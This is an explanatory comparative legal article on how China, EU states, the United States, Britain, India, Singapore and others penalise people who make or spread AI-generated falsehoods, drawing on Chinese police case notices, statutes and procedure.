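# Criminal prosecutions of AI-assisted misinformation: China, the European Union, the United States and other legal systems compared

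## Who can be punished for an AI-made falsehood, and how

An AI-generated falsehood is text, an image, a recording or a video that was made or altered with artificial intelligence and presents something untrue as fact. Since 2023, police, prosecutors and regulators in China, Europe, the United States, India, Singapore and elsewhere have acted against people who made or spread such material. In 2026, a fake video spread online in China showing the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon in Hunan province breaking apart as visitors ran for safety. A user surnamed Ma had made it with AI tools to gain followers, according to Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026). Police took criminal measures against Ma, and the Ministry of Public Security later published the case as one of ten cases of AI-generated rumors.

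Several people and companies can be involved in a clip like Ma's. Ma both wrote the prompt and posted the video, though in other cases one person makes a file and another publishes it. Strangers then reshare it. These users may know different things. Ma knew the bridge was standing, while someone who forwarded the clip to warn a relative may have believed it was real. The companies include the model developer, which builds or runs the model that generates the pictures, and the platform, which hosts and distributes the post. Sometimes there is also a tool seller, which builds a product on someone else's model and sells it for a purpose such as writing articles in bulk. In the full police notice, published in Xinhua's *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例* (2026), officials named neither Ma's AI tool nor the platform, and mentioned no step against either company.

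Platforms often escape punishment in such cases because of intermediary protection, a rule that shields a service from liability for what its users post, usually on conditions. The American rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, is among the broadest. It generally makes platforms immune from liability for users' posts and also protects them when they take posts down (Meese and Tan, 2026, *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation*). Federal prosecutors can still bring criminal charges. In the EU, a host is protected only while it is unaware of illegal content or if it removes the content promptly on learning of it, and the largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create. India also makes protection depend on the platform's diligence. *Regulation of AI-generated disinformation by online platforms* (Xu, 2026) describes a state-led approach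 in China, in which platforms are to moderate content on their own initiative.

It is much less clear whether Section 230 protects a model developer. The law covers information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot's output is arguably the company's own product, though the developer can reply that the user's prompt elicited it. American plaintiffs have tested the question in defamation suits. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 2021 Capitol riot, settled, and then sued Google over its AI products. Meese and Tan describe the Meta claim as successful, but the settlement produced no ruling, so other developers can learn little from it about their legal position.

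### Kinds of proceeding

In May 2026, a month after Ma's video, a user surnamed Zhu published an AI-written article claiming that the Bailong lift, also at Zhangjiajie, had broken down and trapped tourists a hundred metres up for an hour. Police found no breakdown and ordered administrative detention for Zhu, according to 视界网's *净网专项行动：网警查处2起利用AI工具编造涉张家界景区的谣言案* (2026), a notice on a Chongqing broadcaster's website. Administrative detention is a penalty for minor offences and is separate from the criminal system, which handled Ma's case.

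Criminal conviction is the most severe outcome and requires the strongest proof. Courts in both China and the United States must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a Chinese court may not convict on a confession alone. In China, fabricating or knowingly spreading false reports of emergencies carries up to three years in prison, or up to seven if the consequences are serious.

Pre-trial custody can feel as harsh as punishment, but it requires much less proof and no finding of guilt. To approve an arrest, Chinese prosecutors need evidence that supports the facts of a crime and a reason to think that bail would not prevent dangers such as the suspect reoffending, fleeing or destroying evidence.

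Administrative detention is short custody that Chinese police can order without a trial and that leaves no criminal record. It applies to conduct that disturbs public order but is not serious enough for criminal punishment. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), in force since January 2026, police can detain someone for five to ten days for deliberately spreading rumours, or impose up to five days or a small fine in minor cases. A person with several violations can serve at most 20 days in total. Police must now seal the records of all such violations, according to NPC Observer's *What the Controversy Over Sealing Petty-Offense Records Says About Public Engagement* (2025), though China Daily notes an exception for state authorities that need them to handle a case. In the short run, administrative detention can be more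 unpleasant than criminal prosecution, because a criminal suspect on bail sleeps at home, whereas Zhu was held in a cell.

Chinese police also have milder options. In Gansu and Henan, they responded to fake war and disaster news with warnings, deletions and administrative penalties, according to *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

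A regulator can impose a fine without a criminal prosecution, normally on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court applies, and the person fined can contest it before a judge. In September 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission fined a political consultant $6 million over robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary election. The commission did not have to show that any voter had stayed home, because the violation was disguising the caller's number.

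A person injured by a falsehood can sue for civil damages. The plaintiff usually must show only that their case is more likely true than not, though an American public figure must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A defendant who loses pays money but does not get a criminal record.

A platform can close an account without a court's involvement, either under its own terms of service or because officials ask it to. Chinese authorities have combined closures with legal penalties, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Social Disruption and Legal Action in China* (2026). For someone who earns a living from online traffic, losing the account may well hurt more than a fine of 1,000 yuan (about $150).

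Governments can freeze the assets of people whom prosecutors cannot reach. A government puts a foreign person or company on a sanctions list, and banks and businesses under its jurisdiction must then block their funds without a trial. Anyone on the list can ask a court to review the decision, but the court decides whether the government had adequate grounds, which is far easier to establish than guilt.

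### Stages of a criminal case

Much of the confusion in news reports comes from words that mean different things in different countries. "Detained" is the most confusing, with three separate uses in China.

A Chinese criminal case begins when police or prosecutors formally file it because they believe that a crime has occurred and that someone should be held criminally responsible. They can then apply criminal compulsory measures, which restrain a suspect before any verdict. In the translation by China Justice Observer, a legal information site, these are compelled appearance, bail for up to twelve months, residential surveillance for up to six months, detention and arrest. Police can detain a suspect themselves, but an arrest needs prosecutors' approval or a court's decision. Police normally have three days after detaining a suspect to request approval, and can extend this by up to four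 days. For a major suspect in repeated, roving or gang offences, they have up to 30 days. Prosecutors then have seven days to decide, so police can hold a suspect for up to 37 days on their own decision. After the investigation, prosecutors choose whether to indict, and a court tries the case if they do.

The phrase police used about Ma, "criminal compulsory measures", covers everything on that list, so Ma may have been in a cell or at home on bail. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video of Zhangjiajie Glass Bridge Collapse Causes Public Panic* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes Ma as "detained", which is more than the police disclosed.

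The official English text of the procedure law from the National People's Congress (2018) uses "arrest" for the first step, which police take alone, and "detention" for the step that prosecutors approve, the reverse of normal usage. "Criminal detention" is also the usual English name for a sentence of one to six months that a court imposes after conviction. So a person "detained" over a rumour in China may be serving a police penalty, awaiting a decision on arrest, or serving a sentence. The legislature planned to amend the procedure law in 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China*, so these time limits may change.

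In India a case usually opens with a First Information Report, or FIR, the police record of an alleged offence for which officers may arrest without a warrant. It often begins with a complaint from a member of the public, and it may not name a suspect. The FIR is not a charge. Police investigate, with or without an arrest, and then either ask to close the case or send a magistrate a report called the charge sheet. A trial starts only after a judge has examined the material and framed charges. A case may never reach trial, and a High Court can quash the FIR.

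French prosecutors can run an inquiry and summon a suspect directly to trial. In more complex cases they ask for a judicial investigation (*information judiciaire*), in which investigating judges look for evidence of both guilt and innocence. Judges can investigate facts without a named suspect, so a company "under judicial investigation" may face no accusation yet. The formal step against a person or company is the *mise en examen*. It requires serious or consistent evidence that the suspect took part in the offence. English-language reports often translate it as "charged" or even "indicted". Both translations are too strong, because the judge may still drop the case instead of sending it to trial.

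In the United States, a federal felony charge ordinarily requires an indictment from a grand jury. This panel of citizens hears the prosecutor's evidence, normally without the defence present, and decides whether there is probable cause to believe the suspect committed the crime. Many states let prosecutors file charges directly instead. An indicted defendant is presumed innocent until they plead guilty or are found guilty beyond reasonable doubt. Most convictions come from pleas, so in many cases no court tests whether the law covers the conduct. A judge can also dismiss a charge before trial, and defendants in speech cases often request this under the First Amendment.

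The nearest equivalents to an American indictment are the framing of charges in India, the order that sends a French case to trial, and Chinese prosecutors' decision to indict. An Indian first information report (FIR), a French *mise en examen* and a Chinese arrest all come earlier.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most offences of this kind have four elements: a false statement of fact, knowledge or intent, harm, and a causal link between the statement and the harm. Legislatures vary these elements considerably, and some omit the last two.

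It is easy to prove a statement false when anyone can go and look at the bridge. But Ma's caption only advised people to stay at home, and the false claim was entirely in the video. This is common with synthetic images, and it leaves room for argument. A clip may be a parody, or carry a label that many viewers miss. It may also use an invented street to show a real flood, in which case viewers correctly learn that the flood happened.

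AI causes the most trouble over knowledge, meaning whether the person who posted a falsehood knew it was false. Someone who asks a video generator for a collapsing bridge almost certainly knows the footage is fake, so police who obtain the prompt history have their best evidence of intent. But a chatbot user may ask an honest question, get an invented answer, believe it and post it. According to Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines*, one of the AI-generated stories that China's internet authority has singled out as false claimed that the country's post-1980 generation had a mortality rate of 5.2% in 2024. People could easily repeat such a number in good faith.

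Whether someone who believed an AI-made falsehood is liable for spreading it depends on the mental state the law requires. The Chinese criminal provision covers people who fabricate a false emergency and spread it, and people who spread one knowing it is false, so the second category excludes a resharer who believed the story. The provision's application to the person who prompted the chatbot is less clear. A prosecutor could argue that generating a story with a tool is fabrication, and the defence could answer that nobody fabricates what they take to be true. The defence seems to have the stronger argument, at least where the user asked a neutral question. Where recklessness is enough, liability depends on whether the user had real doubts. Where carelessness is enough, as in many civil suits, failing to check may establish liability, and chatbots' warnings about their own mistakes help the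 plaintiff.

The mental element is hard to prove against two other parties in the chain. Someone who publishes hundreds of generated articles unread does not know that any particular one is false, so a prosecutor has to argue that such indifference amounts to intent. At the model developer, probably no employee had seen the false sentence before the user did. The company may know that its model invents things in general, but not that it produced this particular falsehood, so negligence, safety duties and regulators' fines are more natural grounds for holding it responsible.

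Police said that Ma's video frightened tourists just before the May Day holiday and that many people telephoned the park to ask whether the bridge had fallen. Calls are good evidence of harm because they can be counted, though the police gave no number. In Zhu's case they cited only public worry about safety at the resort. They did not explain why one case was criminal and the other was not, but the most likely reason is the degree of disorder, since the Chinese offence requires serious disruption of social order. AI makes such thresholds awkward because one user can now easily put out a great many small falsehoods, none of which disrupts much by itself.

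The causal link is hardest to prove when the damage is financial, though it is also easiest to assert then. A fake video suggesting that the founder of Dongpeng Beverage, a Chinese drinks company, did not drink his own product caused a loss of more than 70 billion yuan in market value, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Video Causes Major Financial and Reputational Harm to Dongpeng Beverage* (2026). Police criminally detained the maker. But the OECD summary is AI-written, and a prosecutor relying on that figure would have to separate the video's effect from everything else that moved the shares. The defendant can also argue that the video would have reached few investors without the platform's recommendation system and thousands of resharers. Legislators can spare prosecutors this problem by punishing falsehoods that are likely to cause harm or that someone spreads in order to cause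 it.

### Kinds of evidence

An arrest is weak evidence of guilt and good evidence of what police care about. The other sources have similar strengths and blind spots.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Which conduct is punishable, and the maximum penalty | Whether anyone enforces the law |
| Police notices and FIRs | That police acted, and their account of the facts | Guilt, the final outcome, or how many cases police never published |
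| Verdicts | Whether a court found the elements proved | How typical the case is, or whether the result will survive an appeal |
| Constitutional rulings | Whether a law against false speech can stand | Whether a particular defendant broke it |
| Sanctions lists | Whom a government holds responsible, and its stated reasons | Facts that a trial has tested |
| Proceedings against companies | Which duties authorities or plaintiffs think a company has | Liability, if the case is pending or settled |
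| Data sets of laws and incidents | Rough patterns, and leads to individual cases | Exact legal status, as with "detained" in the OECD entry on Ma |

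## What the laws make punishable

Suppose a user makes an AI video of floodwater rushing down the main street of a real town and posts it without labelling it as AI-generated, to gain followers. There is no flood, and the people in the clip are invented, but the street is recognisable and worried viewers call the fire brigade.

Four kinds of law might apply. A general false-information offence punishes certain false statements, whatever tool the speaker used. An AI-specific offence applies only to content made or altered with AI. A labelling duty requires a company or a user to mark AI-generated content, and a regulator can usually fine those who don't. Prosecutors can also use older offences written for other purposes, such as protecting elections, preventing misuse of the telephone network or stopping people from wasting the fire brigade's time.

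### General false-information offences

China's main provision, Article 291-1(2) of the Criminal Law, has been in force since November 2015. It punishes people who invent or knowingly spread false information, if this seriously disrupts social order. It applies only to false information about dangers, epidemics, disasters or police alerts. Courts can impose up to three years in prison, a few months' detention or "control", a supervised sentence in the community. If the consequences are serious, the sentence is three to seven years in prison.

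The article does not define serious disruption. When the legislature adopted it, Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that the wording was vague enough to endanger people who just asked questions. China Daily (2015), a state newspaper, said such worries were uncalled for because people who believe a false story when they reshare it commit no crime. But the disruption requirement leaves police a lot of discretion over everyone else. A Chinese journal paper, *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案*, argues that resharers should be criminally liable only if they know for certain that the story is false, and that rumours should not be crimes if they cause no disorder outside the internet.

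Less serious cases fall under Article 29 of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law, which provides for five to ten days of police detention. Huanqiu's *男子编造地震伤亡虚假信息博流量,被警方依法处罚* (2025) quotes the version in force before January 2026, under which police in Yunnan fined a man 300 yuan for inventing deaths in an earthquake. The legislature's revision, which took effect that month, raised the maximum fine from 500 to 1,000 yuan, mentioned disasters by name, and added the word "deliberately" before "spreading rumours". The added word helps people who reshared a story they believed, though police could still argue that someone who meant to share the post spread the rumour deliberately.

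Under the National People's Congress text, if a company runs the offending account, police penalise the staff directly responsible. Someone who voluntarily undoes the damage can get a lighter penalty or none, and police cannot punish a violation they discover more than six months after it ended. If the conduct amounts to a crime, police may not substitute their own penalty for a criminal one.

Britain's offence covers any subject and depends on what the sender intended. Under section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024, a person commits an offence by sending a message they know to be false, without a reasonable excuse, if they intend it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to people likely to see it. Nobody has to suffer the harm. The likely audience includes people who would foreseeably see a reshared copy,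 and a resharer can commit the offence too. Recognised news publishers and licensed broadcasters cannot commit the offence, and a provider of the internet service that carries a message does not count as its sender.

Only the lower criminal courts try the offence. The maximum penalty in England and Wales is six months in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term would rise to 51 weeks if ministers brought a 2003 sentencing provision into force. Parliament repealed older false-message offences at the same time, including one in the Communications Act 2003 that required only a purpose of causing annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety. That offence would have covered a flood hoax much more easily.

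Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, in force since 2019, is broader and much harsher. Section 7 bans communicating a false statement of fact in Singapore if the person knows, or has reason to believe, that it is false and likely to cause one of several listed harms, including harm to public safety, influence on an election and loss of public confidence in the government. An individual faces up to five years in prison and a fine of S$50,000. The maximum doubles to ten years and S$100,000 if the person used a bot or a fake account to speed up the spread. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove than the knowledge required in China and Britain, so a user who pasted a chatbot's false claim without checking it is more likely to be liable in Singapore. Ministers can also order a person to post a correction, and ignoring the order is a separate crime with a maximum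 of twelve months in prison.

In India, section 353 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code in force since July 2024, carries up to three years in prison for false information or rumours in several situations, including when they are likely to cause public alarm that may lead someone to commit an offence against the state or public peace. It exempts people who had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and acted in good faith. Section 54 of the Disaster Management Act of 2005 fits our video better. It carries up to a year in prison, or a fine, for a false alarm or warning about a disaster if the alarm or warning leads to panic.

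Taiwan punishes disaster rumours far more severely. Under the Legislative Yuan's *災害防救法* (2019), spreading a false disaster report that could harm the public carries up to three years in prison or a fine of up to NT$1 million. If somebody dies as a result, the sentence is at least seven years and can be life. The explanatory notes, citing the Supreme Court, exclude people who mistakenly believed, on reasonable grounds, that the event was real.

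The European Union has no criminal offence of disinformation. Its treaties let it define crimes mainly in a list of serious cross-border fields, such as terrorism and computer crime, and disinformation is not on the list. Member states therefore prosecute it under their own laws. France's Press Law of 1881 allows a fine of up to €45,000, but no prison term, for publishing in bad faith false news that disturbs the public peace or is likely to. Italy's Article 656 covers false, exaggerated or tendentious news that could disturb public order, with a maximum penalty of three months' detention or a fine of €309.

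### AI-specific offences

Italy went furthest in writing AI into its criminal law. Law 132 of September 2025, the Italian Parliament's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), added Article 612-quater to the Penal Code. The offence has these elements, according to the text in the official journal, Gazzetta Ufficiale:

- the offender passes on, publishes or otherwise spreads images, video or voices that someone falsified or altered with AI;
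- the material could deceive people about whether it is genuine;
- a person suffers unjust harm, and did not consent to the spreading.

The offence carries a sentence of one to five years. It does not cover text, so an invented news article would not count. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but not if the victim is incapable through age or illness, or is a public authority attacked because of its functions.

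The same law also makes AI an aggravating factor in existing crimes. Judges can increase the sentence for any offence if the AI system was an insidious means, made it harder for people to defend themselves or made the consequences worse. Deceiving citizens in the exercise of their political rights carries one to five years in prison, or two to six if the deception uses AI. Market manipulation with AI carries two to seven years. That provision would fit a case like the fake video about the founder of Dongpeng Beverage better than Article 612-quater does.

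A less noticed part of the Italian law poses a greater risk to model developers. Parliament gave the government twelve months to prepare decrees that include new crimes of failing to adopt safety measures when producing, circulating or professionally using AI systems. Carelessness could be enough for a conviction, but the failure would have to create a concrete danger to life, public safety or national security, which few fake videos do.

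In France, Article 226-8 of the Penal Code has long covered deceptive montages of a person's words or image, and since May 2024 it has also covered material generated by an algorithm. Publishing such material without the person's consent carries one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 for publishing it online. It is not a crime if the material is obviously artificial or the publisher expressly says that it is.

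Since January 2024, South Korea's Public Official Election Act has banned making or spreading realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before an election, even if it is labelled. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (roughly $35,000). Outside that period the material is legal if labelled, and omitting the label leads to an administrative fine.

American states have mostly confined their deepfake crimes to elections and sexual images. Texas's 2019 election law applies to a person who makes a deepfake video and causes its publication within 30 days of an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that never happened. The offence carries up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The law does not cover audio or people who only reshare a video someone else made.

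Minnesota's 2023 law also covers audio and images. It punishes anyone who spreads a deepfake, knowing that it is one or recklessly disregarding the possibility, if the person depicted did not consent and the spreader intends to injure a candidate or influence an election result. A first offence carries up to 90 days' imprisonment, or nearly a year if the offender intends to cause violence. A second conviction within five years carries up to five years. Opponents have been challenging the law in federal court since 2024, and a federal judge struck down California's wider ban in 2025.

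### Labelling duties

China's deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, require companies that offer AI generation to embed technical marks in the output and to add a visible label where it could mislead the public. They also prohibit anyone from using these services to make or spread fake news.

The labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 added duties for platforms and users. A user who posts AI-generated material must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform must check the file's metadata and label the post as AI-generated if it finds an embedded mark, as possibly AI-generated if it finds no mark but the user has declared the content, and as suspected AI-generated content if it only detects traces of generation itself. An AI generation service may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for one, but it must first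 explain the user's duties and then keep a log for at least six months. Police can use that log to find out who made a clip. The measures set no fines. Regulators punish breaches under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, so the size of a fine depends on which law they choose.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names, to mark the systems' output in machine-readable form. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must tell the audience when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

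In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but delayed labelling only briefly. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explained that generators on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, while newer ones had to do so from 2 August. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, noted that the duty to disclose deepfakes was not delayed, and it has applied since August. All of Article 50 is now in force. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to HumanXAI's *The Commission's Transparency Consultation* (2026), and national authorities can impose it on the provider or the deployer.

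Many of the people who make viral falsehoods fall outside Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from this counts as a professional and must label the deepfakes. The guidelines also exclude platforms that only distribute what others made, but encourage them to preserve existing labels. A model on its own is outside Article 50 too, so the duty to mark output falls on the company whose name is on the finished product, which may be a tool seller rather than the model developer.

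The exemption for individuals may not last, because the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could read the exemption more narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court held that publishing a web page open to an unlimited audience was not a purely personal activity under data protection law. The AI Act's exemption uses similar words. If the court read it the same way, an ordinary user who publicly posted a deepfake of a flood would have to label it.

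EU lawmakers have been much stricter about sexual images than about misinformation such as a fake flood, for which the Act requires developers only to mark the file as AI-generated. Under the amending regulation, a company may not market an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards.

India's rules apply to platforms and AI tools. Amendments to the Information Technology Rules in force since 20 February 2026 cover realistic AI-made audio and video of people or events. Services that generate such material must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata. Large social media companies must ask users whether a post is AI-generated, check the answer by technical means and label the post if it is. They must also remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36. The penalty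 is indirect, since a company that knowingly neglects these duties risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts. The rules set no fine for users who make a false declaration, but those users can lose their accounts and be prosecuted for the content.

### Offences aimed at something else

Several older laws could apply to the robocalls that imitated President Biden in January 2024. New Hampshire makes it a felony, with up to seven years in prison, to use deception to try to deter someone from voting, and a misdemeanour to impersonate a candidate in a call. Federal law forbids transmitting misleading caller-ID information with intent to defraud or cause harm. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 statute on automated calls, so callers need prior consent to use them. The caller-ID and consent rules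 don't require the government to prove that the recorded words were false, which makes them attractive in a country whose constitution protects much false speech.

Federal prosecutors can also charge conspiracy against rights, which carries up to ten years in prison, when people plan together to trick others out of voting. The charge does not apply to a person acting alone.

China's criminal code also has a broader offence to fall back on, "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" (Article 293), which carries up to five years in its basic form. A 2013 interpretation by the top court and prosecutors extended it to false information online that causes serious public disorder, so it can cover rumours that are not about a danger, epidemic, disaster or police alert. A list of cases published by Xinhua in November 2026 includes a user surnamed Han, who made AI pictures of himself in police uniform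 among police vehicles. Police took criminal measures without naming the offence. Impersonating an official or picking quarrels seems a better fit than reporting a false emergency.

Several places also protect their emergency services against false alarms. Article 322-14 of the French Penal Code makes it a crime to spread false information that makes people believe in a disaster and is likely to send rescuers out for nothing. Italy's Article 658 punishes anyone who alarms the authorities or people who run a public service by announcing an imaginary disaster. Texas makes it an offence to knowingly circulate a false report of an emergency that would ordinarily bring out the emergency services or put someone in fear of imminent serious injury. Legislators wrote these laws with hoax calls in mind, but the wording also covers videos.

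### The flood video in six places

The example resembles a real case in China. Another user in the November list, surnamed Wu, generated a video of a Guangzhou night market under fast-moving water almost as high as the power lines. There had been no flood, and police took criminal compulsory measures. Most people who post such videos probably get a police penalty instead. OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026), another AI-written summary, reports that four people were detained and 23 others penalised over fake disaster content in several provinces. The missing label would be a further breach but would add little to the case.

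| Place | Offence that fits best | Maximum | Likeliest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | False disaster information | Three years, or seven for serious consequences | The clip did not seriously disrupt social order, so only police detention applies |
| Italy | False alarm | Six months | No authority or public service took alarm |
| France | False report of a disaster | Two years and €30,000 | The clip was unlikely to bring out rescuers |
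| England and Wales | False communication | Six months | The user wanted followers and did not intend harm |
| Texas | False alarm or report | One year and $4,000 | Posting a video is not reporting an emergency, and the First Amendment protects it |
| Minnesota | Probably none | None | The deepfake law needs a real person and an election |

None of the four places with an AI-specific offence could apply it here, because each offence protects real people and everyone in the clip is invented. An Italian hotel owner who lost bookings would seem to have only a weak argument for unjust harm under Article 612-quater, because the requirement of consent makes most sense for someone whose face or voice appears in the material. The EU's definition of a deepfake is wider than the French and Italian crimes, since the Commission's guidelines include events that could plausibly have happened. In France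 and Italy, the user would therefore have to label the flood clip if the account earned money regularly, but would otherwise have no duty under the AI Act.

The British case would depend on intention. A prosecutor could argue that the user must have intended to frighten people, because that is how a disaster clip attracts followers. English juries may infer intention when a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain. Even so, a moment's alarm may not count as more than trivial psychological harm. Public nuisance, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years, would be a bolder charge, because recklessness about causing the public serious distress or inconvenience is enough.

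Small additions to the clip would change the answer. If the user cloned the mayor's voice to announce an evacuation, the French montage offence would apply, and so would Article 612-quater if the mayor suffered unjust harm. Italian prosecutors could probably act without a complaint, because the mayor is a public authority. A caption stating that the flood had closed the polling stations would matter most in Minnesota, where it is a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to knowingly spread false information in the 60 days before an election to stop people voting. That law also covers typed messages, so it would not matter that the water was AI-generated.

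## Police records from China

The earliest known Chinese criminal case over a chatbot's output concerned a false report of a train crash. In April 2023, an article claimed that a train had killed nine construction workers in Gansu, a north-western province. Local cyber police found it on more than 20 accounts at once on Baijiahao, a blogging platform run by the search company Baidu, where it had drawn about 15,000 views. Zheng reported in the South China Morning Post (*ChatGPT*) that police traced the article to a company owned by a man surnamed Hong, searched his home and computer, and then detained him. Police said Hong had fed ChatGPT details of old news stories to get many versions of the same article, which let him evade Baijiahao's check for duplicates.

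Police suspected Hong of picking quarrels and provoking trouble, the broad fallback offence in China's criminal code. *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (Hamilton, 2023) described the detention as one of the first enforcement actions under China's deep synthesis rules, then four months old. But government departments issued those rules, and in China only the national legislature can create crimes, so police needed an offence from the Criminal Law. When applied to online falsehoods, picking quarrels requires serious public disorder, and the only sign of disorder that police published was the number of views.

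It is unclear whether prosecutors ever indicted Hong. Most later police announcements also stop at this stage.

### Ten cases from 2026

On 24 November 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published ten cases of AI-made rumours, which Xinhua reproduced in full. Ma's video of the glass bridge was the first. The last column of the table compares each falsehood with the emergencies listed in Article 291-1(2) of the Criminal Law: dangers, epidemics, disasters and police alerts.

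| User | What the user made with AI | Motive given by police | Sanction | Listed emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | Video of the Zhangjiajie glass bridge collapsing | Followers | Criminal measures | Yes |
| Wu | Video of a flooded night market in Guangzhou | Followers | Criminal measures | Yes |
| Han | Pictures and videos of himself in police uniform | Followers | Criminal measures | No |
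| Sun | Story about a seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan | Followers | Administrative | Doubtful |
| Wang | Screenshot of an entertainer complaining about a cancelled show | A fan's frustration | Administrative | No |
| Zhou | Story that someone had swapped a student's university entrance exam papers | Followers | Administrative | No |
| Shu | Video of a factory making toxic artificial rice | Followers | Administrative | Doubtful |
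| Cao | Report of a norovirus outbreak closing schools in four provinces | Followers | Administrative | Yes |
| Another Wang, and Zhang | Video claiming that a school's uniforms contained plastic | Followers | Administrative | No |
| Xing | Digital double of a public figure, selling goods in a livestream | Sales | Administrative | No |

Shu's rice might count as a "danger" if a court read the word broadly. Sun's story was about law enforcement, but a "police alert" ordinarily means an incident that officers must respond to, and the seizure Sun described was already over.

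The type of falsehood does not explain the sanctions. Cao invented an epidemic and got an administrative penalty, while Han invented no emergency and became a criminal suspect. The amount of disorder presumably made the difference, but police described the effects of Ma's, Wu's, Shu's and Cao's posts in almost the same words, as public panic and disruption of public order. The phrase "public order" comes from the administrative penalty law, and none of the ten entries contains the Chinese word for "serious", which is part of the definition of the criminal offence. Police mentioned wide attention or circulation for Sun's story as well as for the bridge and flood videos, and gave no view counts for any of them.

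Han's case is the hardest to match with an offence. Impersonating an official to cheat people is a crime, with a heavier penalty for posing as police, but prosecutors would have to show what Han gained, and followers would be an unusual gain. Making or selling police uniforms without permission is also a crime, but Han's uniform seems to have existed only in the pictures. That leaves the offence of picking quarrels. Police in Guangxi were more lenient in a similar case. They gave an administrative penalty to a user surnamed Huang, who had promoted a business with AI-made interviews of people in police uniform, according to Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026). Han may have been treated more harshly because he presented himself as an officer, while Huang invented officers, or because of facts that the ministry left out of its two-sentence entry.

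"Administrative penalty" is nearly as vague as "criminal compulsory measures", since it can mean a small fine or ten days in custody. Xing's penalty seems to have included custody, because a Global Times headline described him as detained. Qianlong's *利用AI工具造谣传谣 5起典型案例公布* (2026), a repost of a state television report, identifies the public figure he copied as Cheng Li-wun, who chairs Taiwan's Kuomintang. She was visiting the mainland at the time, and Xing wanted to profit from the publicity. Zhou may have been in custody too, because OECD's *AI-Generated Exam Rumor Leads to Public Misinformation and Detention in China* (2026) describes the detention in July of someone who mass-produced stories about a student's exam results.

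In eight of the ten cases, police used the same phrase to say that the motive was to attract attention and followers. The phrase probably reflects how police classify these cases more than what each person wanted.

### Floods, typhoons and accidents

The criminal offence mainly targets false disaster news, but most people who post it get only an administrative penalty. Even the four detentions over flood rumours in July 2026, which the OECD summarised, may have been administrative.

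On 10 August, the ministry published 15 more cases about floods and typhoons, several of them involving AI, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). A 37-year-old man in Shenzhen used AI to alter local typhoon safety notices. A user surnamed Yang, from Qingyuan in Guangdong, made false notices of school and business closures and spread them on WeChat. Two others posted about a food courier who was supposedly clinging to a utility pole during a typhoon with ten deliveries still to make. Everyone in the 15 cases received an administrative penalty.

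Yang's notices could easily have done more harm than Wu's video of the night market, because people act on official instructions about school and work. Yet Wu, not Yang, faces a criminal case. Wu's audience may have been larger, since WeChat messages often stay within private groups. Police may also have been lenient with users who deleted their posts quickly, as the administrative penalty law allows. The police did not publish audience figures or the reasons for the penalties.

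All five of Shanxi province's cases from June ended in administrative penalties. According to Qianlong, one was Xing's livestream. In another, an employee surnamed Zhao posted a fake video of a workshop explosion at their own company in Datong that supposedly burned a worker's whole face. A user in Changzhi posted about an invented coach accident with two dead and six badly injured, and urged drivers to remember the rules for icy roads. Another user made a fake video of a stadium fire in Taiyuan.

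### Users who may have believed the AI

Nearly everyone in these lists must have known that the event was invented. It is less clear whether the people who spread the false 5.2% mortality rate for people born in the 1980s knew it was wrong. The self-published accounts that spread it in February 2025 cited the national census, but a Shanghai fact-checking site pointed out that a census from 2020 could not show how many people had died by 2024. The state broadcaster CCTV attributed the number to a likely "AI computation error", according to Sixth Tone. Police detained three people and warned six others who had spread the story.

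If CCTV was right, the three may have repeated a chatbot's mistake in good faith. The story described no emergency, so the detentions were probably administrative, under a penalty law that did not yet contain the word "deliberately".

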